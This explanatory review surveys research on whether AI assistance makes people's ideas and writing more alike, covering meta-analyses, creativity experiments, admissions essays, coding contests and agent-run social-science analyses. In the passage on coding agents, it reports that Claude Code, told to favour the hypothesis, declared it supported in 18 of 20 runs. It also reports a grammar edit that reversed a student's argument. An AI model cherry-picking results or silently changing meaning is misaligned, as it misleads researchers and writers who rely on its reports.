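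They found that GPT-4o's product ideas were much less varied when it generated each one in a separate session than when it generated many in one session. Within a session, a model can avoid repeating its earlier suggestions. This matters for ordinary users because when a hundred residents each ask for one idea in their own session, the model generates each idea without taking account of the others.

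### How large is the effect?

Two research teams have done meta-analyses, which combine results from many experiments. To put different measures on a common scale, they divide the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread within a group. The result is called d, or g when it includes a small correction for sample size.

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies and found a small increase in similarity. They give the figure, d = 0.334, in *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, found a much larger loss of diversity, with g = 0.863, based on six results from four studies with 1,017 people. Without one outlier, their estimate falls to 0.656. They also found that people with AI help were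 somewhat more creative than people without it, with g = 0.27.

If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the two curves overlap by 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If we pick one assisted and one unassisted piece at random, the probability that the assisted piece is the more similar to the rest of its own group is Φ(d/√2), which would be 50% with no effect.

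| Estimate | Size | Overlap of the two groups | How often the assisted piece is closer to its group |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Rooij and Biskjaer | 0.334 | 87% | 59% |
| Holzner and colleagues, without the outlier | 0.656 | 74% | 68% |
| Holzner and colleagues, all results | 0.863 | 67% | 73% |

By de Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate, it would be hard to tell from how typical a single story is whether its writer had used AI. They argue that a subtle effect can still matter because so many people use similar systems. This is reasonable, since wide use means the effect applies to more of what a society writes. But it doesn't make the effect larger, because the effect already describes differences across a group of people.

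The estimates differ partly because Holzner and colleagues had little data. Their 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33, and its lower end is close to De Rooij and Biskjaer's estimate. Holzner and colleagues searched for studies only up to May 2025 and included only those in which different people worked with and without AI. That rule excludes the experiments by Padmakumar and He and by Anderson and colleagues, in which the same people did both. De Rooij and Biskjaer included studies up to early 2026 (Dolan, 2026, *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*). Some of those studies compared work published before and after AI writing tools became common, and found a small effect.

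One of the four studies behind the larger estimate may not belong there. Holzner and colleagues list it as a comparison of short stories by 60 models and 59 people, which sounds like a test of AI working alone rather than people working with AI. Such comparisons can produce very large effects, ranging from 0.38 to 5.54 in Terwiesch and colleagues' analysis. At 5.54, the two groups' distributions would overlap by less than 1%.

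Such large numbers partly reflect how researchers calculate d. If each idea's score is its average similarity to a hundred others, the averaging smooths out most of the differences between pairs. The scores then have a small standard deviation, and dividing even a modest gap between groups by it gives a large d. Two experiments with the same loss of diversity could therefore produce very different values of d.

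The smaller estimate is probably the better guide to a typical experiment because it draws on more studies, but it averages over different kinds of task. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more convergence when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, than when they listed uses for a paperclip. Deciding what to do about a lonely father seems more like the transport problem, so the average may understate how much ideas converge when people ask for practical advice.

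### What the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments covered a single session of creative work, though a few also tested people afterwards without AI. Someone asking how to help a lonely father wants advice that works and, unlike someone inventing a toy, doesn't need it to be original. The experiments don't show whether that person would accept a conventional suggestion more readily than a story writer would, or reject it because they know their father. They also used mostly older models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

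Few researchers coded the frames or assumptions behind people's ideas. Anderson and colleagues' 181 categories come closest, but they sort ideas by content. If one person suggested giving a stuffed toy a voice and another suggested giving it wheels, their ideas would fall into different categories, although both people assume that a toy is more fun when it does more. Someone who suggested a toy that does nothing, so that the child has to invent everything, would be questioning that assumption. An effect size (d) for embedding distance can't show whether such people became rarer.

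### Would any shared source do the same?

Psychologists have long known that seeing an example limits the ideas people come up with afterwards, an effect they call fixation. De Rooij and Biskjaer think AI may produce the same effect on a larger scale. If so, a book or a search result could also make people's ideas converge, and an experiment that compares AI suggestions with no suggestions can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of sharing a source. Doshi and Hauser's control group, for example, received no story ideas. A group that received ideas written by people would be a useful addition.

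Lee and Chung's experiments included people who used web search, as Axios' *Study* (2025) describes. But the entirely unique human ideas contrasted with ChatGPT's "Build-a-Breeze Castle" came from what Penn Today calls the "human-only group", so the contrast doesn't answer this question.

Anderson and colleagues' experiment is more informative, because the cards were also a shared source. The researchers had thought the cards might cause more convergence than ChatGPT, since the deck contains a small, fixed set of prompts. They found less convergence with the cards, and suggest that this is because a card leaves the reader to come up with most of the idea. "Turn it upside down" could lead one person to a toy that hangs from the ceiling and another to a toy the child has to look after. ChatGPT's answers were already finished ideas. If this explanation is right, a printed list of finished ideas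 might cause as much convergence as ChatGPT did.

The variety of the suggestions also matters. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports less convergence when the AI's ideas come from varied personas.

Suppose half the town takes its frame for loneliness from some source, while the other half stays spread evenly over the five original frames. If the source suggests only those five frames, and gives two people the same one with probability m, then two random residents lead with the same frame with probability m/4 + 0.15. The 0.15 comes from pairs in which at least one resident didn't use the source.

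| What half the town uses | Chance that two residents share a frame | Effective number of frames (Simpson form) |
|---|---|---|
| A different neighbour each, with all five frames equally common | 20% | 5.0 |
| Three search results with different frames, each equally popular | 23% | 4.3 |
| An assistant that gives a medical answer 92% of the time and a transport answer 8% of the time | 36% | 2.8 |
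| A single leaflet that presents loneliness as a medical matter | 40% | 2.5 |

The leaflet narrows the town more than the assistant does, because it gives every reader the same frame. But few leaflets reach half a town, and people who read usually read different things. An assistant can reach half a town on almost any subject. Its effect depends on what it replaces. The effective number of frames falls from 5 to 2.8 if residents switch to the assistant from asking their neighbours, but rises slightly, from 2.5 to 2.8, if they had all been reading the leaflet.

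## How does an assistant's suggestion become a user's idea?

If an assistant tells a woman that her father's loneliness is a medical problem, and a week later she writes to the council that family doctors should screen for loneliness, there are several possible explanations. She may have seen the assistant's suggestion first and been unable to think of alternatives. She may have asked the assistant to write the letter and never chosen how to describe the problem. She may also have been tired, trusted the assistant, or come to believe the argument while writing it out. These explanations call for different remedies, and researchers can partly tell them apart by changing when and how people get help.

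### Why a common source matters

None of these mechanisms is enough to narrow a population's ideas, because people have always picked up ideas from somewhere. Narrowing also depends on whether they pick up the same ones.

Suppose residents are spread evenly over 20 frames, so that two of them share a frame 5% of the time. An assistant then suggests one of the 20 to everybody. Half the residents adopt it, and the rest stay spread out as before. In a quarter of pairs, both people have adopted the suggestion, so they match. In the other three-quarters, they match one time in 20. The chance that two residents share a frame rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 29%, and the effective number of frames (in the Simpson form) falls from 20 to 3.5.

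Nobody's answer need be worse, and the suggested frame may well be better than the ones people gave up.

If a share *a* of the town adopts the suggestion, the chance of a match is *a*² + (1 − *a*²)/20. That is 5% when nobody adopts it, 6% when a tenth of people do, 11% when a quarter do and 58% when three-quarters do. Because *a* is squared, halving the share who adopt the suggestion removes three-quarters of the increase above 5%. A change in how people work can therefore make matches much less likely even if many people still take the suggestion.

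### Fixation on an early example

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (2024), designers sketched ideas for a chatbot's avatar. Those who saw AI-generated images showed more fixation than the other groups, and their ideas were fewer, less varied and less original than a baseline group's.

If fixation causes assisted ideas to converge, people who think first and consult the assistant later should end up with more varied ideas than people who consult it first. If they don't, something else is causing the convergence.

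Qin, Yang and colleagues (*Timing Matters*, 2025) asked 60 people for points supporting a health claim, for example that excessive daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain conditions. Half had access to GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write three ideas of their own first. Those who wrote their own first submitted more ideas, and their wording overlapped less with GPT-4's.

This is weaker support for fixation than it looks, because the people who thought first had written at least three ideas before they saw any of GPT-4's. Their ideas would have overlapped less with GPT-4's even without fixation. The two groups did not differ significantly in how varied each person's own ideas were. Neither result shows whether different people's ideas became more alike.

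### Delegation of choices the user didn't specify

Burtch proposes a different explanation for the pattern in the Kaggle programs. The choices people specify in a request stay varied, while those they leave open converge on the model's default. Leaving a choice open is called delegation, though the user may not know there was a choice to make.

His clearest example is the random seed, a number a program uses to start a sequence of random draws. Programmers generally think any number will do, so few are likely to mention one when they ask an assistant for code. By May 2026, 92% of the Kaggle programs that set a seed used 42, which was already popular because of a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

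The delegation account predicts that, within a piece of work, the parts the user decides will stay varied while the parts the assistant decides become more alike. The account would be wrong if both became equally alike. Burtch inferred it from finished programs, without seeing what people had asked for, so it needs a test in which researchers control who decides what.

### Effort and trust

Once a fluent answer is on the screen, thinking further takes effort and may not improve it. People may therefore accept the first answer that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. If low effort explains why users' ideas converge, ways of working that demand more effort should keep ideas more varied, and two that demand equal effort should keep them about equally varied.

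A user who trusts the assistant might be willing to think harder but see no reason to, because the assistant seems to know better. Burtch suggests that people may then leave the whole approach to the model, not just details such as the seed. If trust matters, people who trust the assistant more should produce more similar ideas.

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked participants in a creativity experiment how readily they trusted technology. The answers were almost uncorrelated (0.02) with how far each person's idea was from the rest of the group's. But someone can trust technology in general and still reject a particular suggestion, so this doesn't rule out a role for trust. A better test would show everyone the same suggestions and tell a random half that the assistant is unreliable on the subject. Similar warnings in the biased-autocomplete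 experiments made no difference.

### Coming to hold what one has written

People may also adopt a suggestion because they have put it into words themselves. If so, writing with a suggestion should change a person's views more than reading it. The autocomplete experiments fit this explanation, since reading a list of the same arguments changed people's attitudes less.

An assistant's suggestion could become a user's idea if the user forgets where it came from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people listed solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each solution. They used a chatbot for both steps, one step or neither. A week later, they tried to recall which ideas and sentences they had produced with its help.

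People were worst at remembering the source of an idea when they had come up with it using the chatbot and then written the sentence themselves. Their odds of being right were 95% lower than when they had done both steps alone. At those odds, someone who would otherwise be right 95% of the time would be right about half the time. The odds were 86% lower when they had the idea alone and wrote the sentence with the chatbot.

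These results concern memory, not belief. A person can forget where an idea came from and still think it is bad. But someone who mistakes the medical frame for her own idea has one less reason to question it. Of the five explanations, this one has the least evidence on whether people become more alike, because neither experiment measured that.

### When AI supplies the idea, or only explains it

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) varied which part of the work people handed over to AI. They asked 644 writers for metaphors about experiences such as the most boring class they had ever sat through. About half were native English speakers, and the rest were native speakers of 34 other languages. Each answer had the form "It feels like ___. This is because ___."

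A third of the writers wrote without AI. Another third saw five metaphors from GPT-4o, with explanations, before writing. The rest each came up with their own metaphor and then saw five possible explanations of it. The table shows the average similarity between a metaphor and the centre of its group, so a higher number means less variety.

| Writers | No AI | AI suggests metaphors | AI explains the writer's own metaphor |
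|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Metaphors became more alike when the AI suggested them, but stayed about as varied as before when it only explained them. When Dong and Yakura compared metaphors and explanations together, the answers of writers who had help only with explanations were still clearly more alike than those of writers without AI. This fits the delegation account, which predicts that the part the AI writes will converge while the part writers decide stays varied. Dong and Yakura think the explanations converged mainly in style.

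Fixation could also explain this result. The writers whose metaphors stayed varied made the final choice, but they had also thought of their metaphors before seeing any AI text, so this experiment can't separate the two effects.

Dong and Yakura also report that the non-native speakers' extra variety was no longer detectable with AI suggestions. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.024 to 0.006, but a change of that size could be due to chance.

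### When AI asks, suggests or rewrites

Maier and colleagues come closer to separating fixation from delegation. They asked 486 people in the UK for new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. In three of the five groups, people first wrote down an idea alone. Depending on the group, GPT-4.1 then rewrote the idea, suggested improvements, or offered facts and analogies and asked questions about it. A fourth group used an ordinary chatbot, and a fifth had no AI. Experts from a car manufacturer rated the ideas.

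| Group | Variety (average distance from the group's centre) | Quality (1 to 7) | Mental workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.343 | 2.68 | 57 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.378 | 2.70 | 50 |
| AI asks questions | 0.379 | 2.96 | 60 |
| AI makes suggestions | 0.333 | 2.78 | 58 |
| AI rewrites the idea | 0.309 | 3.11 | 41 |

The people who came up with their own ideas and then had the model rewrite them ended up with the least varied ideas. Early exposure to the model's suggestions therefore can't fully explain the loss of variety. A better explanation is that people delegated the work of developing their ideas to the model. In a sample of 20 conversations from this group, 90% of people accepted the rewrite without developing it further.

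Low effort could also explain that result, but not the others in the table. Answering questions and working with suggestions were about equally demanding, but the questions led to more varied ideas. Using the ordinary chatbot was less demanding than answering questions, yet it led to ideas that were just as varied. How people used their effort seems to have mattered more than how much effort they made. Those who got suggestions mostly added details that the model had already proposed, while those who got questions added details of their own.

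In their second experiment, Maier and colleagues asked 640 people for products that students might buy. This time suggestions kept ideas at least as varied as questions did, which is a reason not to conclude that assistants should ask questions instead of making suggestions. The ordinary chatbot kept ideas more varied than the questions did. Only the single-step rewrite did badly in both experiments. A version that rewrote ideas in stages, letting people choose between options, kept them about as varied as the questions did.

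Maier and colleagues point out that some of the variety seen with the ordinary chatbot may have come from people who ignored the limits of the task. Some of the variety lost through rewriting may also have been in how the ideas were written rather than in the ideas themselves, because the embeddings compared ideas in the model's wording with ideas in people's own. Liu and Shu's results suggest that texts can look alike just because they are longer and more uniform.

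### One assistant or two

If the problem is that everyone shares one source, adding a second should help. In the 20-frame example, suppose half the town still adopts a suggestion, but the adopters split evenly between two suggested frames. The chance that two residents use the same frame is then 16% instead of 29%.

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues analysed essays by 247 people, who each wrote one argumentative and one creative piece. Some wrote alone, some had feedback from either Claude or ChatGPT, and others had feedback from both, with each assistant given a different role. For the argumentative essay, one assistant raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. For the creative piece, one focused on imagination and the other on structure.

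The average similarity between the essays' key points was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant but small. The difference between one assistant and two narrowly missed significance (p = 0.065), so the experiment suggests, but does not establish, that adding a second assistant reduces similarity.

The study also gave people either two specialised assistants or one generalist, so it changed both the number of assistants and their roles. If the result holds up, the separate roles are the more likely cause, because models from different companies tend to give similar answers. Testing a group with two generalists, and another with a single assistant that switched between the roles, would show which change was responsible.

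### What it costs to keep ideas varied

The most consistent advice from these experiments is to decide on the main idea before giving the rest of the work to the assistant, and not to let the assistant replace that idea in one step. This takes longer. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, people who had to think first took almost 12 minutes on average, compared with under 10 for those who had GPT-4 from the start.

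Limiting the AI to explanations can also reduce the gain in quality. Dong and Yakura had 351 people rate the metaphors and explanations out of 100. AI-suggested metaphors raised ratings of aptness and explanation by 3 to 4 points for both native and non-native speakers, and ratings of novelty and surprise by almost 5 points for native speakers. When the AI supplied only explanations, native speakers still gained about 3 points on aptness and explanation, but non-native speakers had no significant gain on either. Non-native speakers who want higher ratings therefore have a reason to take the AI's metaphor, although doing so reduces the variety of the collection more.

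The loss of variety may matter either less or more to someone looking for the very best ideas. Suggested metaphors raised novelty ratings mainly among the weakest answers and less among the strongest. This would help a teacher who wants fewer dull essays, but an editor looking for one surprising metaphor would gain little and have a less varied set to choose from.

An easier option for non-native speakers may be to work in their own language and translate at the end. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, 84 of the 228 non-native writers who had access to AI did this. Their metaphors were slightly more varied than those of the non-native writers who used English. But the writers chose which language to use, and the difference was very small (0.421 compared with 0.427), so the result only suggests that the approach is worth testing.

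In both of Maier and colleagues' experiments, people who answered an AI's questions produced better-rated ideas than people without AI, and more varied ideas than people who got a single AI rewrite. The people who answered questions also found the task much more demanding than the rewrite group did. People who used an ordinary chatbot kept their ideas varied with less effort, but their ideas were rated no better than those of people without AI.

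Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between essays written with one assistant and essays written with two, but people with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused. One participant said that getting suggestions from both was distracting and made them less sure of their direction.

In each case, the person who does the extra work gets little of the benefit, much as in the social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser describe. This is a reason to build the better order of work into the product, for example by having the assistant ask users what they think the problem is before it drafts anything.

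### When the assistant does the whole task

These remedies assume a person is there to make the choices. People increasingly hand whole tasks to agents, AI systems that plan and carry out many steps on their own. An agent that builds a website or analyses a dataset makes hundreds of choices based on a request of a few sentences.

*One Tool, One Taste?* (Boussioux, Zhao and Cho, 2026) examines 73 websites that graduate students made by describing what they wanted to an AI service, mostly Lovable. Each student worked for a different real business, and the marking scheme rewarded designs that didn't look like generic AI work. By a measure similar to an effective number, the sites were about as varied as 12 completely different designs. One layout, a banner above a grid of identical cards, appeared on 21 sites, including those of a barber and two IT firms.

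The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much variety Lovable removed. Small businesses' websites already looked alike before AI, and the students had attended the same lectures. The recordings that nine students made of their work are more useful, because they show Lovable's defaults deciding what students didn't specify. In the minutes before eight of their requests, students voiced 38 wishes but typed only 27. One they left out was that the site have no AI-generated images. Later requests were mostly for small adjustments, such as making a page more "professional".

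The students also rarely checked the results for originality, although it was part of the marking scheme. Of their 440 spoken judgements about the results, 15 concerned originality. An AI model classified the judgements, and people had checked only part of its work. In a survey of the wider class, students felt that they had led the work more than the AI had, but how strongly they felt this was almost unrelated to how unusual their sites looked.

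Delegating a whole project to AI can still produce different answers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 teams of researchers had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the whole project 20 times, from research design to written conclusion, with no human help and no memory of earlier runs.

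The 20 runs varied, so delegation does not always lead to a single default. Alizadeh and colleagues coded 174 choices, such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use, and measured how many of them any two analyses shared. The typical overlap was about 0.45 for both Claude Code and a sample of 20 human teams, and 0.70 for Codex. The delegation account therefore needs to add that choices users leave open converge only as far as the agent's defaults do.

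Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Claude Code was more methodologically diverse than the human teams, partly because it ran about 53 analyses per project while the teams ran about 16. That conclusion seems too strong, because if every run works through the same long checklist, each project contains a wide range of methods but the projects still resemble one another. One sign of such a checklist is that all 40 agent plans included a comparison of different sources of immigration data, while none of the human plans did. To settle this, the researchers would need to compare whole projects instead of single analyses.

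Both agents also narrowed the choice of countries, which had varied a lot between the human teams. A quarter of the sampled human teams included countries in Eastern Europe, compared with two of Claude Code's 20 runs and one of Codex's. Half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13 countries as the original study of the question, but only a quarter of the human teams did.

The user's instructions could still have a large effect. When told to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared it supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although the estimates hardly changed. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Researchers with opposite views could therefore get opposite conclusions from the same agent without either of them changing its choice of countries. To include Eastern Europe in the sample, a researcher would have had to realise that leaving it out was a choice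 and ask for it.

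## In everyday writing and work, have ideas converged or only wording?

In experiments, researchers set the task and supply the assistant. Outside experiments, people decide for themselves whether to use one, often with a university place, a prize or a publication at stake. Three large studies compared such writing from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and they reached different conclusions. In college application essays, words became more varied but ideas became less varied. In stories, news and scientific abstracts, style became more uniform, though meaning was reportedly preserved. In computer programs, the wording converged but the approaches apparently did not.

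### College application essays

In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements (short essays in which applicants to American colleges present themselves) written before and after ChatGPT's release. They studied essays from 372,793 applicants. The essays came from four universities, according to an earlier version of the study, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*. The researchers registered their prediction in advance, so they could not adjust it to fit the results.

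The researchers measured variety in words, in sentences within an essay, and across whole essays. After the release, the words became more varied, but the sentences within an essay became more alike in meaning, and so did whole essays. Adam Green, one of the researchers, told Design Observer (2026) that "suddenly everyone's life got a lot more similar".

An assistant can enrich the vocabulary of each essay while making the essays more alike. Suppose a hundred applicants write about losing a football match. If an assistant helps each of them replace the fifth "sad" with "crestfallen", each essay has a richer vocabulary. If it also suggests to all of them that the defeat taught them resilience, the essays become more alike.

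Readers may not notice when ideas converge. In people's own writing, varied words tend to go with varied ideas, but Moon and colleagues found that this link was weaker or reversed in text from language models. Raters judged the later essays more creative, and the richer vocabulary accounted for this. They did so even when they considered many essays together, so an admissions officer reading many essays might also miss the convergence.

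Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas. Some of the participants were applicants from the admissions data. The experiments are good evidence that AI can cause this pattern, but they don't show how much of the change in real essays AI caused. The size of the admissions sample doesn't show this either, because with 372,793 applicants even a trivial change would be statistically significant.

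Some of the apparent convergence in ideas may be convergence in style. Essays could score as more alike because they had the same polish, or because more applicants used up their word limit. But in independent work, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Hu, Underwood and colleagues (2026) argue that models share meaning but differ in form, and that a single embedding score hides this. An earlier study of 2,200 admissions essays, which Inoshita and colleagues describe, found that each additional essay by a person contributed more new ideas than each additional essay by GPT-4.

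### Stories, local news and abstracts

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that AI polishing makes it harder to guess an author's age or politics. The study, which appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, also tracks what people published before and after ChatGPT. It covers 318,490 stories from a Reddit creative-writing forum, 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of US local news sites, and 80,238 abstracts of computer-science papers. The data run from January 2018 to November 2024, or to November 2023 for Patch.

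The researchers scored each text's linguistic complexity and calculated the variance of the scores for each month. The variance fell after ChatGPT's release in all three collections. Among the abstracts, it was already falling before the release, then fell nearly three times as fast. The Reddit stories had shown no clear trend before the release. At Patch, the variance dropped suddenly at the release and then declined slowly, though the slow decline was barely significant (p = 0.049).

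The sudden drop at Patch is odd. ChatGPT came out on the last day of November, and it seems unlikely that thousands of local contributors changed how they wrote within weeks. A change in what the site published would be a more natural explanation.

To connect the declines to AI, Sourati and colleagues estimated each month's share of AI-written text with a detector called Binoculars. They tested whether adding that share to past variance improved predictions of later variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the model predicted each month's variance from the previous 20 months, and the series covered only 83. That left 63 months of data to estimate about 40 coefficients.

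They also had three models rewrite 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. In their main comparison, the variance in complexity fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model, instruction and collection, and rose only when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts. They report significant reductions of 21% to 50%. Across all their rewriting tests, 87% of the rewritten texts had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the original, so they conclude that the core content survived.

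That conclusion needs more support, because a group of texts can lose most of its variety while each text stays close to its original. Suppose the originals have an average similarity of 0.80 to one another, all lie at the same angle θ from the group's centre, and have nothing in common apart from that centre. Two of them then have a similarity of cos²θ, so θ is about 27 degrees. A similarity of 0.95 between a text and its rewrite means the text moved about 18 degrees. If every text moved straight towards the centre, the rewrites would be about 8 degrees from it, with an average similarity of 0.98 to one another.

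| | Angle from the centre | Average similarity between texts | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 27° | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Rewrites, each 0.95 similar to its original | 8° | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Nothing suggests that this worst case happened, but the similarity of each text to its own original can't rule it out. A score of 0.95 also has no fixed meaning, since comments by different people could score higher in Liu and Shu's data.

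This study contradicts Moon's less than it first appears to. Its before-and-after comparison measured only the complexity of the language, so it doesn't show whether the ideas in the stories and abstracts converged. In the rewriting test, the writers had finished their texts before a model received them, so nobody could have asked it for an idea.

### Does meaning survive the editing?

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. The dataset included expert feedback on each essay and the student's own revision. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku then revised the same first drafts. On a map of the essays' embeddings, the students' revisions moved the essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, and mostly in the same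 direction, into an area that had contained no student essays.

Comparing the models' revisions with the students' own is better than applying a fixed threshold, because it shows how far a text's embedding normally moves when its author revises it. But the embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, and the models changed the style a lot. When asked for a general revision, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%.

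The individual examples are more convincing. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked only for grammar edits, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. This reverses the student's reason and turns doubt about the cars into a call for better planning. The edit keeps most of the words about the topic, so its embedding might be almost the same as the original's.

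Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. But participants chose how much to use the assistant, and about half of the 55 used it lightly or not at all. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let the assistant write. Comparing the two randomly assigned groups in full would avoid this problem.

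Light users, who mostly sought information or advice, wrote essays that resembled the unaided ones. Heavy users' essays relied more on statistics and expert opinion, while people who did their own writing argued more from personal experience. This is a change in how people reason, which none of the three large studies measured.

Meaning can also shift without becoming less varied. In the essay-writing experiment *Who Thinks First?* (2026), the average spread of essays was 0.188 for people with an ordinary chatbot and 0.179 for people without AI, but the two groups' essays lay in different parts of the embedding map. By contrast, the heavy users in Abdulhai and colleagues' study formed a tight cluster, but there were fewer than 30 of them and they all answered the same question.

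Abdulhai and colleagues found that criteria changed in real work too. A detector classified 21% of the reviews for a major machine-learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated, although the conference prohibited AI-generated reviews. Among about 9,000 papers with one AI-generated and one human review, the AI reviews gave scores about a point higher on average. They put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance, and more on whether others could reproduce the work or apply it at a larger scale.

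Both reviews were of the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain this. Standards of relevance are part of a conceptual framework, so the assistant seems to have supplied some of the framework as well as the prose. The main weakness is that another model, GPT-4o, labelled the criteria, and it may detect them more readily in text that resembles its own.

### Computer programs

Everyone in a Kaggle contest works on the same problem, so their approaches are easier to compare. Burtch analysed 61,565 programs that 28,926 people published for 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026. The sample excludes practice contests and copies of other people's programs. Before comparing the programs, Burtch removed comments and masked random seeds.

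To separate the effect of a new tool from an existing trend, Burtch fitted this equation to each measure y:

y = b₀ + b₁t + b₂P + b₃tP

t is the number of months since ChatGPT's release, and P is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards. The coefficient b₁ is the trend before the release, b₂ is any sudden jump at the release, and b₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

For the share of seeded programs that used 42, b₁ was 0.31 percentage points a month and b₃ was 0.92. Because b₃ is added to the earlier trend, the monthly increase rose to about 1.23 points, roughly four times the old rate, rather than tripling to 0.92 points as Burtch describes. The higher rate fits the data, since the share was about 42% at the release and 42 months at that rate would bring it to 94%, close to the 92% that Burtch observed in May 2026. The share also rose on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share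 code, and passed 70% in early 2026.

The table shows b₃ for the programs as a whole. Effective rank counts the independent directions in which programs vary.

| Measure | Level at release | Change in monthly trend | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, wording | 0.777 | −0.0017 | −0.0029 to −0.0005 |
| Distance, approach | 0.556 | −0.0007 | −0.0021 to 0.0006 |
| Effective rank, wording | 33.5 | −0.160 | −0.239 to −0.081 |
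| Effective rank, approach | 25.2 | 0.044 | −0.019 to 0.106 |

The change in wording adds up to a fall in distance of about 0.07, or 9%, over the 43 months to mid-2026. Burtch found no significant change in approach, but the confidence interval includes a fall of 0.09, or 16%, so the result doesn't rule out considerable convergence. The distance measure also uses the rescaling that reversed the result for Doshi and Hauser's stories.

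Effective rank doesn't require the rescaling and gives a clearer result. At the lower end of its interval for approach, the loss is less than one direction out of 25. But effective rank ignores the size of the differences, so it wouldn't detect approaches moving closer together in every direction at once.

New contestants who relied on AI from the start could have changed the average even if no one changed how they worked. To rule this out, Burtch repeated the analysis with veterans who had competed before ChatGPT, comparing each person's later programs with their earlier ones. By the first half of 2026, the similarity between veterans' programs and their competitors' had risen by 0.032 in wording (p = 0.04) but had changed by only 0.002 in approach (p = 0.92).

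It is less clear whether "approach" is the right name for the second measure. The measure grouped Burtch's test programs by method, and a second embedding model gave the same main result on the contest data. But the test programs used entirely different methods, so grouping them doesn't show that the measure would detect when two contestants use the same method but disagree about which records are errors and which are the most interesting cases.

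Burtch also compared the programs part by part, which doesn't require an embedding. Variable names, libraries and the functions that load and plot data became more alike, but the calls to machine-learning algorithms did not (p = 0.43). The algorithm result is probably the study's best evidence that contestants' main decisions stayed varied, since it concerns those decisions directly.

One result, however, suggests that approaches converged too. Burtch trained a classifier to recognise AI-written comments, then compared contests with more and fewer programs containing them. Where the share of these programs was ten percentage points higher, the distance between programs was 0.017 lower in wording and 0.009 lower in approach. Both differences were statistically significant. Burtch concludes that there is no evidence of convergence in approach, but it would be more accurate to say that approaches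 converged less than wording, if they converged at all.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what people could leave to the assistant and what the researchers measured.

| Texts | What the assistant could decide | Reward for standing out | What the measures capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| College essays (Moon and colleagues) | Theme, lesson and wording | Strong, but with no score for the essay | Vocabulary; meaning, probably with some style |
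| Texts polished by researchers (Sourati and colleagues) | Wording, and any changes of meaning made while rewriting | None | Complexity of language; closeness to the original |
| Contest programs (Burtch) | Names and routine steps, sometimes the method | Strong, with frequent scores | Wording and approach, separately |
| Student essays edited by models (Abdulhai and colleagues) | Wording and parts of the argument | None | Meaning mixed with style |

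If delegation drives convergence, ideas should converge most in college essays. Contestants usually know that choosing a method is part of the job, but a seventeen-year-old applicant may have no theme in mind, and some colleges allow applicants to ask AI for one. Education Week (2024) reports that Caltech considers it unethical to copy an essay from AI but acceptable to brainstorm with it. Under that rule, applicants must write the essay themselves but can still get their ideas from AI.

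Rewards alone can't explain the difference, because applicants and contestants both want to stand out. Contestants, though, see how their programs score against everybody else's and can try another approach. Applicants never see the other essays, and the only verdict is an admission decision months later, which depends on much else. If they show a draft to someone, Moon and colleagues' results suggest that the reader may well call the assisted version more creative. AdmissionsConsultants' *Why AI Use in Admissions Essays Is Rising* describes a study in which AI-assisted writing went with a lower predicted chance of admission, but by then the applicant can't revise. (The company also has a commercial interest in people preferring human advice.)

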